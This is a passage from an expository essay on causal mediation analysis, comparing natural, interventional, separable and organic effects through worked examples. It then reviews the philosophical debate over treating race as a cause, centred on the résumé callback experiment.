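The total effect is 63 − 42 = 21 points, which is the sum of the natural direct effect (14) and the effect of the extra aspirin users (7). The interventional direct effect (8) and the interventional indirect effect (10) add up to only 18. The three-point difference arises because the patients who gain most from the combination always take aspirin when they choose for themselves, but only 60% of them get it in the lottery.

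If the doctors had asked about aspirin habits at enrolment and drawn separately among habitual users and the rest, the interventional effects would have been 14 and 7, the same as the natural ones. Interventional effects therefore depend on which baseline characteristics the researchers record.

### An indirect effect that reaches nobody

Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, proposed that any measure of mediation should be zero if the feature changes nobody's outcome through the mediator. Natural indirect effects always meet this criterion, but interventional ones may not.

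The simplest failure comes from Yu, Ge and Elwert (2024), in *When Do Natural Mediation Effects Differ from Their Randomized Interventional Analogues*. We can dress it up as a hospital that gives patients a gym pass, where nobody exercises without one:

| | Exercises with the pass | Recovers if she exercises | Recovers if she does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half of the patients | Yes | No | No |
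| The other half | No | Yes | No |

The pass gets the first half to exercise, but exercise doesn't help them. The second half would benefit from exercise but never exercise, even with the pass. The pass doesn't cause anyone to recover, so its total effect and its natural indirect effect are both zero.

Half of the patients exercise with the pass and none without it, so G(1) is "exercise" with probability one half and G(0) is never "exercise". When the hospital assigns exercise by drawing G(1), half of the patients who respond to exercise are assigned it, and they recover. They make up a quarter of all patients, so the interventional indirect effect is 0.25.

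The figure is a correct prediction of what would happen if the hospital made a random half of its patients exercise. It is a misleading description of what the pass does, because the lottery sends people to the gym who would never have gone if they had only been given the pass.

One reply is that the hospital should find out in advance which patients respond to exercise and draw separately within each half, which gives the right answer of zero. Miles's own counterexample is harder to answer this way, because the difference between the two kinds of people shows up only in a variable that the feature itself changes, as the course changed enthusiasm, so researchers cannot record it beforehand. The interventional indirect effect can then be arbitrarily close to 0.25 or −0.25, although nobody's outcome changes through the mediator.

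VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, who helped develop interventional effects, had argued that this could happen only in extremely unusual settings, where the people whose mediator responds to the feature are entirely different from those whose outcome responds to the mediator. Miles answers that a researcher who relies on this is adding an assumption, and that even some overlap between the two groups doesn't guarantee that the effect has the right sign. Suppose the gym pass gets 20% of patients to exercise, and they recover as a result. Another 50% give up their daily walks when they get the pass, but the walks never helped their condition. The last 30% would recover if they exercised but never do. The pass helps 20% of patients through exercise and harms nobody. But the share who exercise falls from 50% to 20%, and exercise would help half of all patients, so the interventional indirect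 effect is (0.2 − 0.5) × 0.5 = −0.15.

Miles applied the argument to a study of HIV patients in Nigeria that compared two drug combinations, with how consistently patients took their pills as the mediator. The estimated indirect effect was a 0.14 percentage point increase in the risk of treatment failure, which was not statistically significant. Miles argues that even if this figure were exactly right, it would not be evidence, without further assumptions, that the choice of drugs had affected any patient's outcome through pill-taking.

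One such assumption is that the mediator's average effect is the same with and without the feature, among people with the same baseline characteristics and the same M(0). If there are also no unmeasured common causes, interventional and natural effects are equal. Miles extended this result to cases where the feature changes a common cause, but Chen and Lin found a counterexample. They show that subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect still gives the natural indirect effect in such cases. This works because the assumption rules out the interaction that otherwise makes the difference ambiguous.

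### Testing whether the two kinds of effect differ

Yu and colleagues explain the gap with a formula that holds by definition, whatever the data. For a mediator that is either 0 or 1, and draws from the whole population,

Natural indirect effect = average of [M(1) − M(0)] × [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)]

Interventional indirect effect = average of [M(1) − M(0)] × average of [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)]

Here the natural indirect effect is the version that keeps the feature at 1. It multiplies the feature's effect on the mediator by the mediator's effect on the outcome for each person, then averages the products. In the gym example, one factor is zero for every patient, so the average is zero. The interventional effect averages each factor first and then multiplies, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The two effects differ by the covariance between the factors, which measures whether people whose mediator responds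 more to the feature also gain more from the mediator. Yu and colleagues consider such links common. For example, a family that is good at using a housing voucher to reach a better neighbourhood may also be good at using what that neighbourhood offers.

Data that are good enough for interventional effects but not for natural ones still determine the total effect, which is the sum of the natural effects. Yu and colleagues therefore test whether the two kinds of effect differ by comparing the total effect with the sum of the interventional effects. If the total and the sum differ, at least one interventional effect must differ from its natural counterpart.

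Yu and colleagues tried this on data from Moving to Opportunity, the American housing voucher experiment. The mediators were neighbourhood poverty and the number of times a family moved, and the outcome was a mental health score. The analysis allowed for the voucher's effect on whether a family moves soon afterwards. The voucher's total effect was 0.084, but the interventional effects added up to only 0.002, so they account for almost none of it. Yu and colleagues call the estimates purely illustrative, because they lacked access to the restricted data and could follow earlier studies only roughly.

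The test can reveal a difference between the natural and interventional effects but cannot rule one out, because the gaps in the direct and indirect effects can cancel. In the aspirin example, the natural direct effect is 6 points larger than the interventional one and the natural indirect effect is 3 points smaller, so the totals differ by 3 points. If the natural indirect effect had been 6 points smaller, the totals would have been equal and the test would have found no difference.

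Some knowledge of the mechanism can fill this gap. If all the equations are linear apart from interactions, and the feature doesn't change how strongly the common cause affects the mediator, the natural and interventional indirect effects are equal. Few applied researchers check whether these conditions hold. Yu and colleagues cite a review of 16 studies that estimated interventional effects, and all 16 contained statements that blurred the difference between interventional and natural effects.

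### Taking the feature apart

Pearl often defended natural effects with stories about products, such as a drug whose manufacturer wants to remove its side effect. In *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) point out that the manufacturer in such a story changes the drug, and nobody sets the mediator to any value. The paper develops an idea Robins and Richardson published in 2010, which is to define direct and indirect effects by changing parts of the feature.

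Their main example is a cigarette without nicotine. Suppose that a trial has assigned smokers at random either to quit or to continue, and has recorded who develops high blood pressure and who then has a heart attack. Nicotine-free cigarettes are about to go on sale, and health officials want to know how many heart attacks their smokers will have. Let N stand for nicotine and O for everything else in the smoke. Everyone in the trial had both or neither, but someone could supply one without the other. Y(n, o) is the outcome when someone sets N to n and O to o. The separable effects are averages of these differences:

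Separable direct effect: Y(n = 0, o = 1) − Y(n = 0, o = 0)

Separable indirect effect: Y(n = 1, o = 1) − Y(n = 0, o = 1)

Invented figures show how the trial can predict the result for a product that nobody in it used:

| | Share with high blood pressure | Heart attacks, normal pressure | Heart attacks, high pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continued smoking | 40% | 4% | 10% |
| Quit | 20% | 2% | 6% |

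Now assume that nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, that the rest of the smoke does not affect blood pressure, and that blood pressure and heart attacks have no unmeasured common cause.

1. Only nicotine affects blood pressure, so smokers of nicotine-free cigarettes have high blood pressure as often as people who quit, which is 20%.
2. Nicotine has no other effect on the heart. At any given blood pressure, smokers of nicotine-free cigarettes therefore have heart attacks as often as ordinary smokers, which is 4% or 10%.
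3. Their overall rate is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2%.

The same reasoning gives the rate for people who take nicotine alone, which is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.6%:

| | With the rest of the smoke | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nicotine | 6.4% | 3.6% |
| No nicotine | 5.2% | 2.8% |

The 6.4% and 2.8% figures were observed in the trial, and the other two were derived using the assumptions. The separable direct effect is 5.2 − 2.8 = 2.4 percentage points, and the separable indirect effect is 6.4 − 5.2 = 1.2 percentage points.

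The third step is the mediation formula. Pearl needed the cross-world assumption to derive it because he interpreted the 5.2% as an average of Y(1, M(0)). Here the 5.2% is a forecast for people who smoke a particular product, and the derivation doesn't refer to one person in two situations or require anyone to set blood pressure. Once the cigarettes exist, an ordinary trial can check the forecast. A rate of 4.5% in a large trial would show that one of the assumptions was wrong.

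Robins and colleagues give an example where splitting the feature reveals an error that other experiments would not reveal. In an invented study, some villagers join a trial that randomly assigns them ivermectin, a drug for river blindness, or a placebo. Other villagers decide whether to buy the drug. The drug sometimes sets off an immune reaction that damages sight, so the trial runs a clinic to treat the reaction. The feature is being in the trial, the mediator is taking ivermectin and the outcome is eyesight. Villagers who readily accept medical care are more likely to buy the drug outside the trial and to use a clinic if there is one.

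This willingness does not bias comparisons inside the trial, where chance decides who gets the drug, or outside it, where there is no clinic. A researcher who assigned both trial membership and the drug at random would therefore find no sign of a common cause. But willingness links M(0) to Y(1, m), so the mediation formula gives the wrong answer. Someone could discover this by opening a clinic without random assignment, where villagers choose for themselves whether to take the drug.

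### Each part must keep to its own path

The forecast for nicotine-free cigarettes depends on each part of the cigarette acting only on its own path. This assumption about chemistry and physiology may be false. For example, nicotine also raises the heart rate, which could strain the heart without raising blood pressure much. In that case, the separable effects would still be well defined, because an experiment could still compare the products, but forecasts of them from the old trial would be wrong.

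A variable on both paths causes similar trouble. Suppose that smokers exercise less, and that exercise affects both blood pressure and heart attacks. If only nicotine reduces exercise, or only the rest of the smoke does, the trial still determines the rate for nicotine-free cigarettes, by a different formula in each case. If both reduce it, the trial does not determine the rate, because nobody in it had the level of exercise that one part alone would produce. *Causal mediation analysis for a time-to-event endpoint* (2026) makes the same distinction for studies of survival. Separable effects can still be well defined when the assumptions needed to calculate them from existing data fail.

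Chen and Lin point out that a trial of all four combinations can check whether each part acts only through its own path on average, but not whether it does so in every person. Nicotine might directly harm some hearts and directly protect as many others, and the averages would look the same as if it did neither. Chen and Lin prove that the separable indirect effect can then differ from zero even if the feature changes nobody's outcome through the mediator, so it fails Miles's test too. Guaranteeing that it passes requires assuming that each part acts only through its own path in every individual. Chen and Lin show that this assumption is stronger than Pearl's, and no experiment can check it. The effect of removing nicotine remains useful to a health official without this assumption, but it measures mediation only if the assumption holds.

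### When there is nothing to take apart

Some features are harder to separate into parts than cigarettes are. *Evaluating causal indirect effects when mediators are left-censored* (2026) divides an antibody treatment into an antiviral part, which lowers the amount of virus, and an immune part, which affects the patient's illness in other ways. A single molecule has both effects, so the split is only conceptual until someone makes an antibody that has only one of them.

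Whether the school could offer the course without its effect on projects depends on how the course produces that effect. If a weekly reminder leads students to do projects, the school can keep the lessons and drop the reminder. The average student will then do two projects and score 20. But if the lessons themselves make students want to practise, the school can't keep the lessons and remove the effect.

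*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) concludes that separable effects are a different quantity from natural effects, not a generally better substitute, and that they require a split of the treatment that makes sense for the subject. Without such a split, a researcher who insists on possible experiments can still fix the mediator or draw it at random, provided that someone can set it. The school can set the number of projects, but if the mediator were enthusiasm, which the school cannot set, she would be left with the total effect. She could report a natural effect only by dropping her requirement that the experiment be possible. There is a further dispute about whether a trait such as race has parts that anyone could change separately.

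### Several mediators

Researchers often want to separate more than two paths. The course may raise enthusiasm, enthusiasm may lead to projects, and both may raise the score. *Reframing cross-world independence for identifying path-specific effects* (Lai, Yu and Huang, 2025) extends separable effects to any number of mediators that follow one another in this way, and describes two levels of detail.

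In the coarser version, the feature has one part for each variable it affects. The course would have three parts, which act directly on enthusiasm, projects and the score respectively. With p mediators there are p + 1 parts. This version doesn't separate the effect that enthusiasm has through projects from its other effects.

The finer version gives each path its own part. Two mediators make four paths: the direct one, one through enthusiasm only, one through projects only and one through both. With p mediators there are 2ᵖ paths. Two of the four parts act on enthusiasm, one for its effect on the score and one for its effect on projects. To calculate the effects, researchers have to assume that the two resulting levels of enthusiasm are unrelated, although both belong to the same student. It is hard to think of a course where this would be true.

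Lai and colleagues also argue that the cross-world assumption fails because researchers have left mediators out of the model, and that researchers can approximately satisfy it by including enough of them. This fits the enthusiasm example, where the model left out enthusiasm, which the course affected and which in turn affected both projects and scores. It fits the knee surgery example less well, because there a gene slowed walking in people without surgery and caused scars in people who had it. If a researcher added scarring as a second mediator, the gene would still link walking speed without surgery to scarring after it, so she would have to measure the gene itself.

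Chen and Lin apply a three-part split to prenatal care, dividing it into help with smoking, prevention of pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy) and everything else. Adequate care may reduce smoking, which affects both pre-eclampsia and premature birth. Using estimates from an earlier study, they report that the first part lowers the odds of premature birth by 0.7%, the second raises them by a statistically insignificant 0.06%, and the rest lowers them by 54.3%. The earlier study calculated these numbers as effects along paths, without splitting care. Because the formulas are identical, the numbers can also be read as effects of separate services. However, the data only compare women who had adequate care overall with women who did not, so they cannot show that each service would act only on its own path.

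### Adding a treatment instead of removing a part

Lok (2015), in *Defining and estimating causal direct and indirect effects*, proposes what she calls organic effects. Suppose that a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points on average and reduces heart attacks, and that doctors want to know whether it also protects the heart in some other way. They could give some patients the drug together with enough salt to raise their blood pressure by 10 points again. The experiment has three groups, shown here with invented rates:

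| Group | Heart attacks |
| --- | --- |
| No drug | 8% |
| Drug | 5% |
| Drug and salt | 7% |

The organic indirect effect is the two points that the salt takes away, and the organic direct effect is the remaining point. The two effects add up to the total effect because the first two groups are those of an ordinary trial.

The added salt has to meet two conditions. Among patients with the same baseline characteristics, those given the drug and the salt must have the same spread of blood pressure as they would without the drug, although each patient's own value may differ. The salt must also affect heart attacks only through blood pressure, so that a patient on the drug with a given blood pressure has the same prognosis with or without the salt. Doctors could test both conditions in the three-group trial. The second condition is unlikely to hold if the drug changes a common cause of blood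 pressure and heart attacks, so organic effects do not solve the problem of the enthusiastic students.

Lok and Bosch (2020), in *Causal organic indirect and direct effects*, reverse the design by adding the treatment to patients who are not on the drug, for example by cutting their salt. This shows what a drug would achieve through the mediator alone. They use this design to judge possible HIV cures before anyone tries them. Using data from 124 patients who had paused their usual medication, they modeled how a measure of remaining virus predicted whether the infection stayed suppressed. They then estimated the benefit of a hypothetical treatment that tripled the odds of the virus being undetectable on that measure.

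### What each option gives up

| Effect | Experiment that would show it | Do the parts add up to the total effect? | Is the indirect effect zero if nobody's outcome changes through the mediator? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural | None, unless people can return to their original state | Yes | Yes |
| Interventional | Assign the feature and a randomly drawn mediator value | Not always | Not always |
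| Organic | Add a treatment that acts only through the mediator | Yes | Not always |
| Separable | Supply one part of the feature without the other | Yes | Only if each part keeps to its own path in everyone |

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish researchers who want to explain a total effect from those who want to know what an intervention would do. A researcher who wants to explain why the course adds 15 points needs parts that add up to 15 and an indirect effect that is zero when projects play no role. Natural effects meet both requirements, but they rely on an assumption she cannot test. A health official deciding whether to allow nicotine-free cigarettes needs the separable effect, and whether it counts as mediation hardly matters to him. If a hospital plans to change how many patients take aspirin without controlling which ones, interventional effects come closest to answering its question,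 though they may not explain what the drug did in the original trial.

When the feature changes no common cause of the mediator and the outcome, researchers use the same mediation formula for natural, interventional and separable effects, so readers cannot tell from a published number which effect was meant. Chen and Lin advise researchers to interpret the estimate as an interventional effect, which needs the weakest assumptions, and to claim more only if they can defend it. The advice is safe, but it leaves researchers describing what would happen if someone assigned the mediator at random, when most of them originally wanted to know how the feature works.

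## The objection that some features cannot be changed on their own

All the effects so far compare outcomes under two values of a feature, and assume that the same person could have either value. This is reasonable for the course, because the school can enrol a student or turn her away. Some critics argue that the assumption fails for race. They say that better estimates of the direct effect of race would not solve the problem, and neither would choosing a natural effect over a controlled one, because nothing in the world corresponds to changing a person's race while the rest of her stays the same. Much of the argument concerns an experiment that seems to change race in this way.

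### The résumé experiment

In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published "Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?" They wrote fictitious résumés, randomly gave each one a white-sounding or Black-sounding name, sent them to employers who were hiring, and counted the callbacks for interviews. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks, as Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues report in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025). Employers also responded more to résumé quality when the name was white-sounding.

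Weinberger (2023) reports in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that Bertrand and Mullainathan chose the names by starting from the racial distribution of names on birth certificates and then surveying people about which race they associated with each name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately common among African Americans but which respondents did not recognise as African American.

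In *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (Phenomenal World, 2019), the philosopher Lily Hu sets out the standard reading of the result, which she rejects. On this reading, an employer's decision may depend on the applicant's race and on the contents of the résumé. Since the résumés differ only in their names, the contents cannot explain the gap, so it must be the direct effect of race. In the notation used here, race is X, the contents of the résumé are M and the callback is Y. The experimenters set M to the same value for everyone and measured the average of Y(1, m) − Y(0, m), a controlled direct effect. The court in the Carson case asked for the same comparison.

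The experiment varied the names of fictitious applicants, not anyone's race, so concluding that race made a difference takes a further argument. Some statisticians had long doubted that any such argument could work. Paul Holland held that an attribute like race cannot be a cause in an experiment, because a person with a different value of it would no longer be the same person. Race also comes before nearly everything else about a person, including schooling, income and way of speaking. These may depend on race, so an analyst who holds them fixed may be holding mediators fixed.

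### No otherwise identical person

Kohler-Hausmann (2019) thinks these doubts concern the wrong problem. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, she accepts that a question can make sense even if nobody could carry out the change it describes, but she objects on the basis of what race is. Like most social scientists, she is a constructivist, holding that history and not biology divided people into races. Slavery, segregation, immigration law and unequal access to housing, schools and jobs turned skin colour and other visible signs into markers of social position. For her, race consists of the resulting social relations and meanings, and skin colour only indicates it.

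An experiment on race alone would need two candidates who differ in race and in nothing else. If race were a bodily trait like freckles, a researcher could produce such a pair. But if race consists of social relations, a researcher who changes only an outward sign of race has not changed the person's race, and changing it would also change much else about the person.

A researcher who tries to make a Black and a white applicant equally well educated ends up making them differ in some other way. If she lists a high school diploma for both, an employer may take it as weaker evidence of the Black applicant's ability, because segregation left many American cities with worse schools in Black neighbourhoods. If she gave the Black applicant a diploma from a well-known, mostly white school, some employers would suspect that the school had lowered its standards to admit him. She could list the same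 racially integrated school for both, but many cities have hardly any. Matching their test scores would not solve the problem either, because a score partly measures the schooling she was trying to equalise.

Kohler-Hausmann gives a similar example about sex. A man and a woman with identical résumés apply for jobs wearing identical skirts, and employers make the man fewer offers. But a skirt means something different on a man in a society that expects men not to wear skirts. Whether the result shows sex discrimination depends on what we think an employer may fairly expect people to wear.

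Kohler-Hausmann does not conclude that such experiments are useless. She argues that most people accept the résumé experiment as evidence of discrimination because they believe that Black and white applicants with those credentials deserve the same response, not because the experiment isolated race. She calls discrimination a thick ethical concept, Bernard Williams's term for a word that both describes and judges an act, like "brutality". In a 1984 television sketch, the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and a shopkeeper gives him a newspaper for free. Kohler-Hausmann agrees that without the make-up he would have had to pay. But if a shopkeeper charged only customers with freckles, those customers would also have paid nothing without the freckles, and we would call him odd, not discriminatory.

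The freckles example shows that a difference in treatment caused by a trait is not enough for discrimination, but not that the comparison itself is meaningless. Suppose that employers in the skirt experiment make offers to 30 of every 100 women and 10 of every 100 men. The gap of 20 percentage points is real, and repeating the experiment would confirm it. But we cannot describe it as the effect of sex alone, because only the men broke a dress code. Kohler-Hausmann's argument is therefore strongest as an objection to how researchers describe the gap.

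### One wage gap, three direct effects

A second argument by Hu, in Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020), does not depend on difficulties with changing race. It concerns the choice of which variables to include. One way in which race affects wages in the United States is that Black and white workers tend to end up in different segments of the labour market, some of which pay better than others. Analysts can represent this in two graphs, which she labels Simple and Complex:

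- Simple: race → wages
- Complex: race → segment → wages, and race → wages

An analyst who draws the Simple graph treats the segments of the labour market as part of the background that explains how race affects wages, just as we treat oxygen as part of the background when we say that striking a match causes fire.

Some invented numbers show what the choice does. Suppose that 80% of white workers and 40% of Black workers are in the better segment, and that average hourly wages are:

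| | Better segment | Worse segment | All workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White workers | $30 | $20 | $28 |
| Black workers | $28 | $18 | $22 |

In the Simple graph, the direct effect of race is the whole $6 pay gap. In the Complex graph, it is $2, the gap within each segment. The other $4 is an indirect effect through segment, because white workers are 40 percentage points more likely to be in the segment that pays $10 more.

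Suppose we look closer and find that a promotion adds $8 to anyone's wage in either segment, and that employers promote half of their white workers but only a quarter of their Black ones. That difference is worth a quarter of $8, which is exactly the remaining $2. If the analyst adds promotion to the graph, the direct effect is zero:

| Variables between race and wages | Direct effect of race | Through those variables |
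| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $6 | $0 |
| Segment | $2 | $4 |
| Segment and promotion | $0 | $6 |

The three analysts agree on every wage, promotion and causal relation. But if they define discrimination as the direct effect of race, they will report discrimination of $6, $2 and $0.

Every direct effect depends on the chosen variables in this way, as the fertiliser example showed when the agronomist added leaf nitrogen to her model. This would not trouble her, because she never took the direct effect to be a separate thing in the world with its own size. Researchers on discrimination often do see it that way, and Hu describes two ways they might defend this view. They can define the direct effect negatively, as whatever remains after they account for every indirect path, but then it depends on which paths they draw. Or they can define it positively, as the effect of racial animus, meaning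 hostility towards a group.

A gap in the data is not enough to meet the positive definition. The résumé experiment alone could show hostility to people named Jamal as easily as hostility to Black people. And if employers preferred Katies to Claires, nobody would conclude that they were hostile to Claires, because Claires are not a social group. Researchers infer animus from what they already know about race and from their belief that they have excluded every other explanation, and that belief relies on the negative definition again.

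The experimenters made Greg and Jamal alike only in the contents of their résumés, not in traits such as liking the colour green or keeping guinea pigs. They did so because they judged, on moral grounds, that employers are entitled to consider what is on a résumé and should ignore everything else.

Hu's argument implies that there is no single direct effect of race on wages, but each row of the table still has a clear meaning. If a regulator made employers pay Black workers the white average for their segment, the gap would fall from $6 to $4, and someone considering that rule would need to know about that $2 reduction. The table doesn't show which row measures discrimination. Adding a variable for promotion brings the direct effect to zero, but an employer who promotes white workers twice as often is still just as suspect.

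Analysts often read a figure like the $2 as the gap that would remain if Black and white workers were spread across the segments in the same way. This reading assumes that everything else about race and pay would stay the same, which is the autonomy assumption in every structural causal model. Hu also doubts that this assumption holds for race. If race no longer sorted people into better and worse jobs, employers might see and treat Black workers differently within each segment too. This prediction could be wrong, and data on today's segments cannot test it.

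### What the employer perceives

In the most widely used reply, James Greiner and Donald Rubin (2011) take the employer, not the applicant, as the unit of study and the employer's perception of the applicant's race as the treatment. A researcher can change this perception by changing the name on an application. The applicant's schooling and earlier jobs come before the employer learns the applicant's race, so they are not mediators of this treatment, and the researcher can hold them fixed without removing any of the effect being studied.

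The reply fits the résumé experiment well. But Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that, under it, the employer is not answerable for anything that happened before the employer saw the résumé. If earlier discrimination gave Jamal a weaker résumé, the study does not measure that effect.

Weinberger thinks the reply ties the question too closely to one person at one moment. An experimenter who counts callbacks doesn't need to know how many people sat on the hiring committee or when each of them noticed the name. He also points out that perception cannot replace race throughout a causal graph, because this employer's perception did not affect how the applicant got her qualifications. The second point matters only to someone who wants to model the whole process, but Greiner and Rubin set out to study a single decision.

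In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise a more serious difficulty. They imagine an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman who moves her mouth and waves a small stick, with warts and a pointed hat in one version and without them in the other. The woman's movements are the same in both, but viewers of the first version see a witch casting a spell, and viewers of the second see a lady waving a branch and talking to herself. The anthropologist might say that she changed only whether viewers took the woman for a witch and held the woman's behaviour fixed, but she also changed what action they perceived.

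They argue that race works similarly, and cite experiments in social psychology. In one, people were more likely to see a push as violent if they thought the person pushing was Black. In another, people were more likely to classify someone as white if he wore high-status clothes. A prosecutor reading a file therefore perceives a Black man with no earlier arrests, or a white man with none, rather than perceiving race and the number of earlier arrests separately.

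Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prosecutor expects an average white suspect to have one earlier arrest and an average Black suspect to have three. A researcher gives her two files that each list one arrest. The white suspect's record is what the prosecutor expected, but the Black suspect's has two fewer arrests than she expected. To make both records equally unsurprising, the researcher would have to list one arrest for the white suspect and three for the Black suspect. The researcher can keep either the record or the prosecutor's surprise the same across the two files, but not both, because the prosecutor's expectation depends on race.

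Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that researchers have been combining two aims, measuring everything that perceiving race does and measuring unlawful discrimination, although a study can achieve one without the other. A researcher who adjusts for income or criminal record, to be sure that race alone explains the result, has to take one of two positions. She can claim that people who perceive a suspect as Black form no beliefs about his income or record, which several studies of Black-sounding names contradict. Or she can accept that they do form such beliefs and remove part of the effect anyway, because she thinks it is fair to act on them. The second position may be defensible, but she has to defend it as a view about fairness. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also reject the line Greiner and Rubin draw between the decision being studied and earlier injustice, since that injustice produced the beliefs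 the decision-maker already holds when reading the file.

How much this objection matters depends on the study. Bertrand and Mullainathan held the rest of the résumé fixed but did not control how employers read it. If a name led an employer to think less of the same degree, and so made a callback less likely, the measured gap includes that effect. The 50% gap in callbacks is the total effect of the name, with the rest of the résumé held fixed. The objection is more damaging to studies that adjust for a judgement formed after the decision-maker knew the person's race, such as an officer's opinion that a driver was nervous. It also weakens the inference from "no gap" to "no discrimination", because two people with the same file may not have the same claim to leniency.

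### Parts of race and signals of it

The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow (2016) proposed that race is a "bundle of sticks". Some parts of the bundle, such as ancestry, cannot be changed, but a researcher can change others, such as a name, a dialect or a neighbourhood. The idea resembles the separable effects that Robins and colleagues defined using the example of a cigarette with the nicotine removed. The résumé experiment measures the effect of one part of race, the name.

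Treating race as a bundle of sticks makes each experiment well defined, but it leaves two gaps. Weinberger observes that the experimenters did not change names arbitrarily. Replacing Greg with Brad also changes the name stick, but it would tell us nothing about race. The names mattered because they gave employers information about race, which the bundle metaphor leaves out.

Kohler-Hausmann objects that the sticks may not keep their effects when they are changed one at a time, because each has its meaning only within the whole arrangement. Mossé and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that sends out so many résumés from applicants named Jamal that it changes what employers in a city associate with the name. They regard this as a problem for sweeping policies, not for a typical small experiment. But even in a small experiment, the effects of the separate sticks may not add up to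 an effect of race.

Weinberger himself proposes that a name is a signal of race, and that experimenters manipulate the signal to learn about race. An ordinary intervention on the name would cut its connection with race, because the experimenter would decide the name. In a signal manipulation, the experimenter sets the name to what it would have been if the applicant's race had been different. Changing Jamal to Greg is informative because the applicant might well have been named Greg if he were white.

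Weinberger notes that this is how researchers define an indirect effect, such as Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0). So once the name is in the graph, what the standard reading treats as the direct effect of race becomes an effect that runs through the name. This effect is closer to an interventional effect than to a natural one, because Bertrand and Mullainathan drew names at random from a list. They also used only names that people recognise as Black or white, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much an employer learns about race from an ordinary applicant's name.

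Weinberger answers the charge that this view treats race as biological by comparing race with the authenticity of a painting. Social convention makes an original worth far more than a perfect copy. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to see how the price changes, but a dealer could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. Authenticity is different from the label, even though people can change only the label.

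Weinberger makes the same reply to an example of Kohler-Hausmann's, in which people without royal status step off the pavement for Royals, who wear purple capes and carry sticks. She says that they step aside for a Royal and not for a cape. Weinberger agrees, but points out that putting a cape on a commoner and seeing whether people step aside is still a good test of whether they treat Royals differently. The test would not show why Royals have their status, or whether it is just.

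The method works when a researcher can isolate the signal, which Weinberger acknowledges is often impossible. In 2017 some academics restaged a 2016 US presidential debate with the sexes reversed, using actors who copied the candidates' words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male version of Hillary Clinton even more than they had disliked her, and asked why he smiled so much. Perhaps her sex had not harmed her, or perhaps a fair comparison required the man to smile less. In the second case, other gestures would need adjusting too, with no obvious place to stop. After enough adjustments, we would be asking how the public treats male politicians in general rather than how Clinton would have fared as a man. Weinberger concludes that causal claims about race and sex make sense in some settings and not in others. He thinks we need the ones that make sense, because a law against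 racial discrimination has to distinguish an employer who rejects someone for her race from one who simply dislikes her.

Mossé and colleagues object that the account works only if names, schools, neighbourhoods and jobs are all signals of race rather than parts of it. Race would then consist only of appearance and ancestry, a view that Kohler-Hausmann and Hu reject. The objection seems to me less pressing for the résumé experiment than for a debate or an interview, because an employer who sees only a résumé can learn the applicant's race from little besides the name.

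### Red and crimson

Mossé and colleagues reply to this objection while accepting the constructivist view. They begin with a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson square, we can correctly say that it pecked because the square was crimson, or that it pecked because the square was red. But being crimson did not cause the square to be red, because being crimson is one way of being red.

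A single causal model cannot contain both the exact shade and the broad colour as variables, because models require modularity, which means that each variable can be set without thereby setting another. Nobody can change a square from red to blue while keeping it crimson. Mossé and colleagues therefore use two models, one with exact shades and one with broad colours, and a rule that assigns each shade to a colour. The broad model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if changing the shade and then translating into colours gives the same result as translating first and then changing the colour. Both orders give the same result for this bird, since any change from a red shade to a blue one stops the pecking.

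They treat race as the broad variable. The detailed model contains attributes such as a person's appearance, ancestry, name, schooling and neighbourhood, and a theory of race supplies the rule that assigns each combination of attributes to a race. Changing someone's race means changing enough of these attributes that the rule gives a different answer. An intervention on race must therefore change some of its constituents, and we should expect this, just as we expect changing an object's colour to change its shade.

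The framework also lets researchers ask whether race is a good variable at all. Suppose employers call back 12 of every 100 applicants named Greg who went to Harvard, and the rule counts either a change of name to Jamal or a change of university to Howard, which is historically Black, as a change of race. If each change alone lowers callbacks to 8, the effect of race is 4 callbacks per 100 whichever change the researcher makes. If the name change lowers them to 8 but the university change only to 11, the effect is 4 for the name and 1 for the university. A single figure would then be an average, and the researcher would have to choose its weights. Mossé and colleagues leave open whether there is a rule for race under which different changes have similar enough effects across different settings.

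They also point out that the same résumé may describe a typical white applicant but a very unusual Black applicant, or one who does not exist. A researcher may still care about that comparison, for example if she thinks that Black and white graduates of the same mostly white school deserve the same opportunities, but she has to explain why.

### Effects and constituents

The school's course shows why it matters whether something is an effect of a feature or a part of it. Projects are an effect of the course, so the school can hold them at two, although it must then enforce a cap and gets an answer of 6 points instead of 15. But the course consists of lessons, so the school cannot enrol a student in it while holding her lessons at none. A lottery or a larger sample would not help, and a regression that included both enrolment and lessons would have no data on students who took the course without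 lessons.

Much of the dispute about race is over which of these cases applies. If race is only appearance and ancestry, schooling, jobs and neighbourhood are its effects, and a direct effect that excludes them is well defined, though it may not be the effect we want to measure. If they are part of race, nobody can change race while holding all of them fixed.

Some constructivists count only appearance and ancestry as part of race, while others add social facts. Mossé and colleagues describe a theory by the philosopher Paul Taylor on which race also includes the housing, employment and insurance conditions that go with a certain appearance and ancestry. The timing of a variable can help to show whether it is part of race or an effect of it. A callback that has not yet happened cannot be part of the applicant's race when the employer reads the résumé, so Mossé and colleagues treat it as an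 effect, even though the jobs people get contribute to what race is later on.

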